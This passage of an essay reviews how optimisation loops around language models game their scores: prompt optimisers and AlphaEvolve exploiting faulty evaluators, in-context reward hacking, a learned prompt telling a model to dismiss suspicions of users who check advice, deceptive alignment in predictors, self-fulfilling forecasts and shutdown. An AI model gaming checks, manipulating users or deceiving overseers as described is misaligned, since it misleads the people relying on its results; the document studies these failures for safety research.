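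| Prompts compared | Chance that at least one has the shortcut | Winner's quality without shortcuts | Winner's quality with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 18% | 1.77 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2.29 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 2.72 | 1.31 |

With 1,000 prompts, the winner usually has the shortcut, but only about two prompts have it, so the program has little to choose from. With 10,000, about 20 have it, so the program can again pick a fairly good one. If the shortcut also lowered quality by 2, the winner among 1,000 would have an average quality of −1.1, worse than a prompt chosen at random.

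These figures assume random draws. A search that learns from its scores can find a rare shortcut much sooner, because even a small step towards it raises the score. Wahi's searches ran for only about five rounds each.

### Feedback without any change to the weights

Similar failures can occur within a single conversation. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, call this in-context reward hacking. They mention another group's experiment in which a language model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, which nobody had asked for and the measure did not penalise. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

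Pan and colleagues ran an experiment to look for a gap between a score and the quality it was meant to measure. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities graded the essays by the same criteria, without seeing the conversation between author and judge. The judge's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where the human graders also saw steady improvement.

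The shared conversation seems to have caused the gap. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that was given only one essay at a time produced scores close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

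In this experiment, the model received a score and a critique and then wrote the next draft. No program picked the best of several essays, so the pressure came only from the feedback. Any shortcut affected only one essay, whereas a shortcut in an optimised prompt affects every later use of that prompt.

### Changing weights, selecting answers and rewriting prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a second paper by the same engineer, compares three ways of raising a score: training a model's weights, selecting the best of several answers and rewriting the prompt. It reports no new experiments with language models, but it works through an example with five possible answers.

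The five answers have true qualities of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The model initially gives them probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, so its average quality is 0.31. One faulty score overrates the two rarest answers, which are both poor. Another overrates the most common answer, which has a quality of 0. Simple formulas represent training and a prompt with limited influence, while selection takes the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 answers.

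| Method | Best quality reached, rare answers overrated | Final quality, rare answers overrated | Final quality, common answer overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selecting answers | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the score overrates rare answers, selection works best with eight samples and gets steadily worse with more. The limited prompt does little harm because it cannot make the rare answers likely enough. When the score overrates the common answer, the same limit does not help, because the model already produces that answer half the time. In this case, selecting the better-scoring of just two answers lowers the average quality to 0.18.

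The example shows why a limit on how much behaviour can change is not enough. In selection, the number of samples sets such a limit, which grows only as the logarithm of that number. A cap on edits to a prompt sets no comparable limit, since one short sentence can change a model's behaviour completely. The formulas do not model real training or real prompts, so the example does not show that one method is safer.

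Studies with real models don't give a consistent ranking either. GEPA beat reinforcement learning on most of its tasks. Wahi cites another study in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that left the weights unchanged. Wahi also cites work on a simpler prompt search, in which the better method depended on the task.

### Can people read the exploit?

An optimised prompt is ordinary text, so a person can at least look for instructions to cheat. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one task, simulated users asked about strange suspicions, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice before.

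Anyone who read the resulting prompt would understand the exploit. The prompt opened with instructions on how to "maximize reward". The model was to check each user's history and dismiss the suspicions of anyone who consulted doctors or lawyers. If a user followed advice without checking it, the model was to treat the suspicion as "objectively true".

Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. A clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described the cheating. The trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning, and very rarely wrote that they were sorting users by trust. The researchers chose tasks in which a model can cheat without reasoning about it, so the comparison probably favours prompts more than it would on other tasks.

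A language model then deleted the passages about cheating. This generally reduced the cheating and improved performance on the real task, because the rest of the prompt contained useful advice. Sometimes the remaining text still caused some cheating indirectly. If a model already cheats without being told to, the best prompt need not describe the exploit. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so some of what the trained models learned may be hard to put into words.

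Other optimised prompts are readable, but their effect is hard to predict from the text. The instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy to 10% asked for an answer in a set format and mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. The model then ended most replies with the placeholder for the answer instead of a number. A reviewer might delete the trivia as clutter but would be unlikely to guess its effect.

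Small changes in ordinary wording can have effects that are just as unpredictable. In OPRO's tests, "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% accuracy and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, but a combination of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", gave only 49.4%.

Some shortcuts look suspicious only when compared with the original request. Singhal and colleagues optimised 148 writing prompts with requirements that a program could check. When a user asked for at least 50 sentences, TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. The text still passes the check, and a margin is sensible if the model miscounts, but the user no longer gets what they asked for. The researchers used a language model to look for such changes.

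| Prompts | Flagged for gaming the criteria | Passed the checks in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to change as little as possible | 31% | 75.7% |

The same model flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed, so the absolute figures are probably too high. But the gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is too large for false positives to explain. TextGrad's prompts were also 14.7 times as long as the originals on average, which makes them harder to review.

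### Is this only tuning?

An engineer might object that prompt search is ordinary tuning, in which people choose the measure, a program adjusts the wording, and the model remains a tool. Many of the results fit this description. GEPA's gains carried over to new problems, and the prompts it produced for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, which would be unlikely if they merely exploited one model's quirks.

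Some of Wahi's searches also worked as intended. On a set of 100 contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 used for the search and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. Wahi considers this good evidence of a real improvement, but a rise of 10.5 points on 19 contracts is only two more passes.

The objection is right that people supply the measure, but it explains less well what happens when the measure fails. An engineer tuning a prompt by hand would see that an empty list of criteria can't be an improvement, because she can compare the result with what she wanted. The search compared prompts only by their average error, and it promoted the empty one. You could predict which prompt would win only if you knew how the program computed the score, and going by what the engineer wanted would have misled you.

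To fix this, Wahi put some of the engineer's other requirements into code. Fixed checks can now reject a new prompt even if a language model approves it, and a program reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. In about 50 rounds of search, these safeguards stopped 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

"Tuning" is a better description once the search has ended, because nothing adapts until somebody runs the search again. But the model will keep using any shortcut in the prompt, even if that shortcut no longer raises the score.

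## A store of past programs decides what the model sees: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for computer programs instead of prompts. Ordinary code stores programs with their scores, shows some of the better ones to a language model and has it write another. The model's weights stay fixed, so the search can steer it towards high-scoring programs only by changing its input.

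### The loop

Google DeepMind introduced the method with FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch pairs a pretrained language model with an evaluator, a program that runs and scores each suggestion. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

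Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor. A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Code draws a "parent" program and several other successful programs from the store. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
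2. A language model writes changes to the parent, each consisting of a piece of old code and its replacement.
3. Code applies the changes, and the evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the store with its scores.

Like GEPA's pool of prompts, the store keeps a variety of programs in use and does not always supply the current best one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version for encryption software in which only correct, high-ranking programs return to the store.

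| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Contents of the prompt | Little besides earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background |

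FunSearch is the clearer example of a predictor without a goal. Its models were small and trained only on code, and their prompts contained little except earlier programs. A model that continues code accurately will tend to follow two good programs with a similar third, so the choice of examples alone could steer its output. AlphaEvolve's prompt also includes an instruction to improve the program, and its Gemini models have been further trained to follow such instructions, though not to pursue a high score on the particular task.

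### What AlphaEvolve has found

The usual way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that takes 48, and it improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. An expert might have gotten any one of these results in a few months, but the researchers, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed only a day or two.

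A correct construction stays correct even if somebody later finds a better one. For example, AlphaEvolve raised a bound on the sums and differences of sets of integers from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians have since raised it to 1.1731. In 2026 the system raised the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each, according to Znews' *Google gây sốc*. One of these numbers is the fewest guests a party needs to guarantee that either 3 all know each other or 13 are all strangers to each other, and its lower bound rose from 60 to 61.

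Other groups have built open-source systems on the same principle, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google also offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, supplying the models, the store and the code that builds the prompts. Customers are responsible for the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of agents with formal verification, in which a computer checks proofs.

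### How much the store adds

To measure what the store contributes, Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the model the same starting program every time. Another version kept the store but left the background information out of the prompt. They tested both on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size. The full system did significantly better than either version. On matrix multiplication, it also beat versions that used only a small model, let only one function change or did not let the model revise its own instructions. They plotted curves of a combined score, averaged over three runs, but gave no figures for the size of each effect.

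Storing past programs can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program took 15 successive changes. If the model had a 1% chance of finding each change once the previous ones were in place, a search that kept every improvement would need about 1,500 attempts on average. With the same 1% chance for each change, an attempt to make all 15 at once from the starting program would succeed with probability 0.01¹⁵, or 10⁻³⁰. The real gap is smaller, because a model can make several improvements in one attempt.

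The calculation also assumes that each change raises the score by itself. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system sometimes did poorly when small improvements did not raise the score. In one problem, seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width must all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched, because it improved as the cylinders got closer to touching.

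They also give figures for the effect of background information. One task was to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running sum of every d-th term, for any d, stays between −2 and 2. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before its progress slowed. When the researchers suggested a particular kind of sequence, it reached 380 in the same time, though the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. On another problem, it could not beat the known bound of 2.6571 until they showed it code for a standard construction. It then lowered the bound to 2.6390.

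The store hardly mattered for several classical inequalities, where the model produced the form of the known solution within one or two rounds, probably because it recognised the problem. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on an easy problem, and it never found the most elaborate constructions on a harder one.

Showing the model less can also help. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a method that worked for problems of every size, they got better results by showing the model earlier solutions only for small sizes. This seemed to steer the model toward a general pattern.

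Much of the search happens outside the language model. For most of the mathematical problems, each program in the store was itself a search procedure. The evaluator gave the program perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best construction so far, and scored it by the best construction it found. A single call to the model could lead to a search through millions of constructions, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much selection went into the final result.

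### Exploiting the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. In their clearest example, they tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover a known curve describing networks of points and links. For each share of pairs of points that are linked, the curve gives the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles.

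The system had to propose 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one by its share of links and its share of triangles, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area meant a better score. The mistake was to assume that the lines would never go below the true curve.

For example, a network with half of all pairs linked can have zero triangles, and one with two thirds linked can have as few as 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between them, at 58.3% of pairs, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%, so the line passes through a region where no network exists. AlphaEvolve spaced its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the true curve as possible, and scored better than any correct answer could.

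The researchers then replaced the straight lines with a bound that can never fall below the true curve. With the same two networks, the new bound is 22.2% at 58.3%, which is too high instead of too low. The system could now lower its score only by finding networks closer to the true curve, and it converged on the correct solution.

In the project's first experiment, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated its integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function whose integrals the evaluator got wrong, so it received impossibly high scores. Other exploits relied on evaluators that checked a condition only at certain points, or on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

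An unexpectedly good score is sometimes valid. In a problem about polynomials, the researchers thought they knew the exact limits, but AlphaEvolve found examples outside them. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. They proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. The search followed its score as it had in the triangle problem, but here the evaluator's scores were correct.

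### Whose goal is it?

The loop passes the causal test while it runs, because changing the evaluator changes which programs it finds. Georgiev and colleagues used the same method to minimise the area of overlapping triangles in one problem and to maximise the volume of a solid in another.

An experiment with a puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows that the score can matter more than the instructions. The puzzle is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n-by-n grid, leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. For a 36-by-36 grid, an easy arrangement takes 70 tiles and the best takes 45. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square values of n, such as 36 and 49. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but the one the researchers tested on other sizes gave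 inconsistent results. This behaviour suggests that AlphaEvolve's goal was the one set by the evaluator.

Talk of a goal can be useful even if AlphaEvolve is just an optimiser. In *math discovery at scale*, a post about the project, Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors, accurately describes it as a variant of traditional tools that maximise or minimise a given score. But the researchers also used the idea of a goal to predict what the system would do. In a problem about polygons, they designed the score to prevent it from moving some points very close together or very far apart. They also confined the touching cylinders to a box in case the system exploited rounding errors with nearly parallel ones. They would have had no reason to take these precautions if they had expected the system only to imitate good mathematics.

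The exploits are weaker evidence of a goal in the language model. In the triangle problem, the researchers asked only for 100 lists of numbers, without saying what the problem was. The model therefore had little way to tell a legitimate solution from an exploit, and the store would have kept the exploit either way. Gemini might still tend to look for loopholes, perhaps because of its training on coding tasks. Researchers could test this by hiding the scores and drawing examples from the store at random. If the model still proposed exploits unusually often, selection for high scores could not be the explanation.

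The people who write the evaluator also have a goal, but their first attempt may not express it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper about how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. In the triangle problem, the mathematicians noticed that the result was impossible and changed the score. They and AlphaEvolve together formed a system that pursued the true curve, while AlphaEvolve alone would have kept pursuing a small area.

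### A search confined to its evaluator

AlphaEvolve's search can affect only what its programs can reach while the evaluator runs them. A function that exploits errors in the numerical integration gets a high score but no money, computing power or influence over the researchers. The loop can gather evidence only through the evaluator, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments.

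This limit comes from the evaluator, not from the loop. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster code for Google's AI chips, the evaluator timed each program on real chips. Georgiev and colleagues also tried letting the evolved programs call language models. If an evaluator mailed the charity's letters and counted the donations, every step of the search would affect real people, and an exploit might be a letter that deceived them.

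The results of a confined search can still have large effects once people use them. AlphaEvolve found a rule that helps to decide which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. The rule divides the processor power and memory a job needs by what each machine has free. If these two fractions are p and m, the machine's score is

−(p + m + m/p + p/m),

and the machine with the highest score is preferred. Suppose a job needs half of one machine's free processor power and half of its free memory. That machine scores −3. Another machine would also give up half its free processor power but only a tenth of its free memory, so it scores −5.8. The rule prefers the first machine, because the job would leave the second with plenty of memory but relatively little processor power to go with it.

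The search used a simulator based on past workloads. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on more recent workloads before Google adopted it, and it now recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. The rule only ranks machines the scheduling software has already found suitable, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine unable to run it. Like an optimised prompt, the rule stays fixed until somebody runs another search.

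AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for code used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. The system therefore helped train the family of models it runs on, but only because people chose to use the code. The faster code doesn't change what the training rewards.

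## A person chooses what to ask a powerful predictor

AlphaEvolve works only where someone can write an evaluator, and nobody knows how to write one for a plan to reform a hospital or a theory of how to make AI safe. A person who asks a predictor for either has to judge the answers herself. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed using very capable predictors in this way, with people choosing the questions and the model only predicting. This may keep goals out of the model, but much then depends on how the person asks and when she stops asking.

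### The proposal

Hubinger and colleagues assume that developers have trained a model to predict text, images and video far more accurately than the models of 2023 could, and that it has no other aim. Asking such a model what an AI system would say is risky, because the system it predicts may not be safe. They suggest asking what skilled humans would write. Their running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A person might proceed like this:

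1. She describes what she would observe if good human research existed, such as a paper on a research forum, with its web address and date, and signed endorsements from experts.
2. The predictor infers what sort of world would contain these things.
3. It generates the text that the paper would most likely contain.
4. She reads the text and decides what to do with it.

The extra observations help exclude other explanations. For example, "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" might be the title of an April Fools' joke, so she can add that the book did not appear on April 1st and that reliable newspapers reported on it. She can also describe a researcher starting a project and ask the predictor what the results will be after a year.

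The method can deliver only what humans could conceivably produce. Hubinger and colleagues put this limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could do in five years under perfect conditions. They hoped this would be enough to work out how to align the next, more capable models.

Rubi Hudson's *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) describes another use. A person thinks of a plan, such as a new law, the predictor forecasts what would happen, and the person decides whether she likes the result. For this purpose, the predictor only has to forecast better than people do.

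### Why prediction looked comparatively safe

The proposal fails if the predictor secretly has another goal. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goal predicts well during training only so that developers will deploy it. They thought this was less likely with prediction than with other training objectives, because accuracy is a simple aim.

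Every capable model needs a detailed picture of the world. A model that satisfies human preferences also has to represent those preferences, which are complicated. A deceptive model could have a much simpler goal and work out during training what its developers want to see. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour the deceptive model. Accuracy is about as simple as any goal a deceptive model could have, so a bias towards simplicity would give the deceptive model little or no advantage over an honest predictor.

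The honest predictor also needs a rule for how events in the world end up in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that the simplest such rule might be unsafe, and suggested collecting the data as straightforwardly as possible. Hudson adds that training each prediction separately helps keep the model myopic, so that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy on one forecast to make later ones easier.

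### Observations are not causes

A person who prompts a predictor can specify only what somebody would observe. She can ask what happens next if a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but she can't specify that the diamond is really there, because the camera could show the same image if a thief had put a screen in front of it. Similarly, she can specify that experts have endorsed a paper, but not that the paper is correct.

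The most likely cause of an observation may change as the request becomes more ambitious. An exceptionally strong game of chess would most likely have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they had a GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI, which ended with the statement that "an AI writer" had written it. When they asked for the author's name at the start of the article instead, the model gave the name Sophia.

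To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose AI systems write 1% of all documents on a subject, and half of those documents would meet any of the three standards below.

| Standard that the prompt asks for | Human documents that meet it | Chance that the predicted author is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50% | 1% |
| Outstanding | 1% | 34% |
| Almost beyond human ability | 0.01% | 98% |

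It matters if the predicted author is an AI, because that AI might manipulate its readers. The predictor need not be hostile, or even especially capable, for its output to be dangerous. If a human researcher did her honest best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write, it would be unwise to follow her advice. Hubinger and colleagues also note that, without some further precaution, predicting the future is safe only if dangerous AI systems were unlikely to appear in it anyway.

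One precaution is to add observations that make AI authors less likely, such as a disaster at the factories that make computer chips. Hubinger and colleagues even consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but spares enough safety researchers to continue the work. There is a limit to this, because a superintelligence that already existed could fake any observation. Let b be the probability the predictor gives to such an AI existing and faking what the prompt describes, and let h be the probability that the same observations arise honestly. If both are small, the chance that the AI is behind them is about

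b / (b + h).

If b is one in a million and h is one in ten million, the chance is 91%. Making the story more elaborate lowers h but does not change b.

The limit also makes it risky to feed one answer into the next question. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is less likely to come from an honest source than research that takes a year. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to divide a problem into parts and ask about each separately. But if each answer has an independent 1% chance of coming from a manipulative author, 100 answers have a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

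Their simplest advice is to ask for less. The person lists requests from modest to ambitious, tries them in order and stops when the answers no longer improve. If the model can write nothing better than the outstanding document in the table, asking for the third standard would bring no benefit but would raise the chance of an AI author from 34% to 98%. The method requires her to recognize when the answers have stopped improving.

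### What a convinced reader has selected

Suppose a hospital manager asks a predictor for a plan to cut waiting times, and rewords the question until a plan convinces her. She wants shorter waits, but her criterion is whether the plan convinces her. So if she lost patience with long reports, she would end up with a shorter plan, but if a change at the hospital made the plan unworkable and she didn't notice, she would still keep it.

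In the table below, 10% of the plans that the predictor generates are sound.

| How the manager works | Sound plans she accepts | Flawed plans she accepts | Chance that her final plan is sound | Plans she reads on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first plan that convinces her | 80% | 20% | 31% | 4 |
| Does the same, but asks for a confident tone and famous endorsements | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2 |
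| Checks why each plan would work | 80% | 1% | 90% | 11 |

Her judgement helps, since a plan chosen at random would be sound only 10% of the time, but persistence doesn't improve the odds further. In the first row, the plan that convinces her has a 31% chance of being sound, whether it is the second she sees or the fortieth. Rewording the question may lower that chance if she learns which phrases produce persuasive text. If she instead collects many plans and keeps the most convincing, she is selecting on a faulty score, as the prompt optimisers did.

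The manager in the third row also knows what would make her plan fail. Suppose it moves routine operations to weekends, when the operating theatres are empty. If several anaesthetists resign, she can see that the plan no longer works and look for one that needs fewer of them. A manager who only ranked the plans knows only which one read best, so she would have to start again, or might not realise that she should.

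She also needs to understand why her prompt worked. Critics of the proposal argue that its advantage over ordinary training depends on people knowing what they have conditioned on. If she keeps changing the prompt until the answers look better, without knowing why they do, she is doing by hand roughly what reinforcement learning from human feedback does automatically, where people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

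People will find it harder to understand the answers as models improve. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that many current methods rely on people reading and understanding what models produce. If people couldn't do that, he writes, the work would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only proofs that a computer can check, but objected that people can't state most of what they want in that form. Formal checking now covers much more mathematics and software than it did in 2023, but it would not help the hospital manager.

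### When similar questions get different answers

Another objection is that two prompts that seem equivalent to the person may lead to radically different advice. Her choice of words would then determine which advice she gets, even though she had no preference between the two prompts.

Hubinger and colleagues found something like this when they asked a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted it when the date was changed to 2100, so a sensible doubt about texts from the future doesn't explain all its answers. It also accepted reports of midterm elections in years that had none. Someone who asked this model for research from 2050 could not have known what they were conditioning on.

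Defenders of the approach reply that larger models depend less on phrasing. This may be true on average, but the person can test it by asking the same question in several ways. If the predictor advises against an operation in four answers and recommends it in a fifth, she learns that its answer is unreliable. She loses that information if she keeps only the answer she was hoping for. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all five phrasings could lead the predictor to imitate the same mistaken or manipulative author.

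### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecast can also change what it predicts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, so people sell their shares and the market falls. Most of them would have preferred a rise, but each is still better off selling.

When a published forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, because few customers withdraw their money. If the forecast is 99%, nearly everyone withdraws, and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average logarithmic loss is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second, because a bank that almost certainly fails is easier to predict. A model that took its own influence into account would therefore score better by forecasting 99%.

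Ordinary training doesn't settle whether a model would do this, because the model's predictions never affected the historical data it learned from. If readers protected themselves by ignoring forecasts of disaster, they would act only on forecasts that look good to them, which would create an incentive to find predictable futures that merely look good.

Hubinger and colleagues considered asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast. They were pessimistic about this, partly because other AI systems might still anticipate the forecast and act on it. Hudson has worked on asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In the bank example, the model would give one forecast for the case where customers leave their money in the bank and another for the case where they withdraw it, which reveals the choice that a single forecast would have hidden.

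### Switching the predictor off

Porby, who defined goal agnosticism as having no unconditional preferences about the outside world, argues that a system built around a predictor can be easy to shut down. A system whose goal is to collect donations has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't collect any more afterward. An ideal predictor has preferences only about the probabilities it assigns to the next token, so the fact that someone is about to switch it off is relevant only if it helps predict the text.

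The argument relies on the fact that a predictor can affect the world only through its outputs. To discourage people from shutting it down, it would have to assign some words a higher probability than the evidence justifies, and training penalises that error. Such a predictor also has no reason to hide its internal workings from researchers. The ordinary code around it can include a simple off switch. If the system has already started dangerous machinery, people will also need a plan for stopping that machinery.

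This covers the predictor, but not everything people might build with it. A prompt about an engineer determined to keep a machine running could lead the model to write out steps for disabling the off switch, and a program that executed those steps would resist shutdown. Porby accepts this and also sees a gap when the model predicts its own output, because any answer may then turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone can't exclude a harmful one. The person asking the questions may also have a reason to keep the predictor running. For example, a hospital that relies on it for its daily schedule will be reluctant to switch it off.

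### Temptation and accidents

People using a predictor that only answers questions must still generate possible actions and evaluate their outcomes, and they will be tempted to automate that work too. Hudson says this takes only some scaffolding, meaning code that lets the model do both. A company that builds the best predictor will therefore be able to build a powerful agent at about the same time. Hudson thinks the largest risk to the proposal may be that developers build the agent instead.

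Porby expects people to build agents from predictors and doesn't object to it. Porby thinks companies have little reason to build reckless ones, because a system that ruthlessly pursues a badly specified goal is useless as well as dangerous. This is less reassuring when the harm falls on someone else. A company may be quite satisfied with a trading system that makes money through insider trading and hides the evidence. Porby also concedes that an agent-free predictor doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, and attributes at least three quarters of the total risk of catastrophe from AI to misuse, broadly defined.

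Demand for agents already exists. Coding agents went from niche to ubiquitous in less than a year, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025).

Accidents can happen even if nobody gives the system a bad goal. A predictor might be far better than humans at designing microbes but only slightly better at foreseeing what they will do. Suppose a person asks for a microbe that breaks down plastic waste and releases the one the predictor designs. It works, but it also destroys the insulation on electrical cables. Neither the person nor the predictor aimed for this, and neither checked carefully enough. A system with the goal of keeping the cables intact would have had a reason to check, whereas a predictor without goals examines the consequences only if the prompt calls for it. Porby counts such cases as accidental misuse by people. That seems fair if the person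 could have known what to ask, but it helps little if the danger was beyond her understanding.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger lowered his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from predictive training alone to 1–5%, from the 5–10% he gave in early 2024. Models trained only to predict had remained predictors even as they grew much larger.

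But leading models now receive a lot of other training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* recalls an old comparison of machine learning to a cake, in which learning by prediction is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. With agents, it adds, reinforcement learning may use a larger share of computing power than this comparison suggests. Hubinger was most worried about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because money and influence help with almost any such task. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. In late 2025 he still considered it the greatest concern, although developers had not yet done much of it.

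Reinforcement learning can raise the same problem as ambitious requests. Hubinger describes it as selecting among the characters a model can imitate. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so training may favour a character from science fiction instead. As the model improves, imitating its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave begins to earn more reward, so training favours that behaviour. The reward then has much the same effect as asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess, even though nobody wrote such a request.

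Marks and colleagues still find the conditioning view useful for trained assistants. They treat each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. Other researchers had trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people. Similar training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. On the conditioning view, this is because someone who writes insecure code on request isn't necessarily malicious. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of this work, raises the possibility that longer training will make models less like imitated characters.

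In the discussion of Hudson's essay, a critic raised a practical objection to waiting for pure predictors, arguing that larger models used only for prediction would be riskier than smaller ones made as useful as possible by other means. Hudson agreed that larger models are riskier, but expected developers to build them anyway and wanted to address their dangers in advance. The critic then gave the example of a model that could already speed up safety research tenfold if developers used every method to bring out its abilities. Developers using prediction alone might need a model two generations later to get the same help, and that model would be more dangerous because it was more capable.

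When a person consults one of today's leading assistants, its developers have therefore already selected for certain kinds of answer, and that selection has changed the model's weights. Porby's argument about shutdown assumes that training rewarded only accurate prediction, so it does not automatically apply to such a model. The person also cannot rely on careful wording to get what a skilled human would have written, because the model may instead give the kind of answer that earned the most reward.

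## A language model writes its own next prompt

A person using a predictor can read each answer and decide what to ask next, or she can leave that step to the model. In the second case, a scaffold of ordinary program code carries out the model's commands and puts each output into the model's next input. The model's outputs then determine much of its input, although a person usually still states the goal. Such a system can work for hours on one task. It is hard to tell how much of this persistence comes from the loop, because the models used in today's loops have also been trained to succeed at tasks.

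### The loop

Suppose a programmer wants an online shop's checkout to respond faster. A typical loop has five steps:

1. She states a goal: 95% of checkouts should take less than 120 milliseconds, and all the shop's tests should still pass.
2. The model writes a subgoal, such as finding the slowest database query, and a command for it.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model receives.
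4. The model reads the longer context and writes its next subgoal and command, until it ends its turn.
5. A judge compares the results with the goal and either stops the loop or starts another turn.

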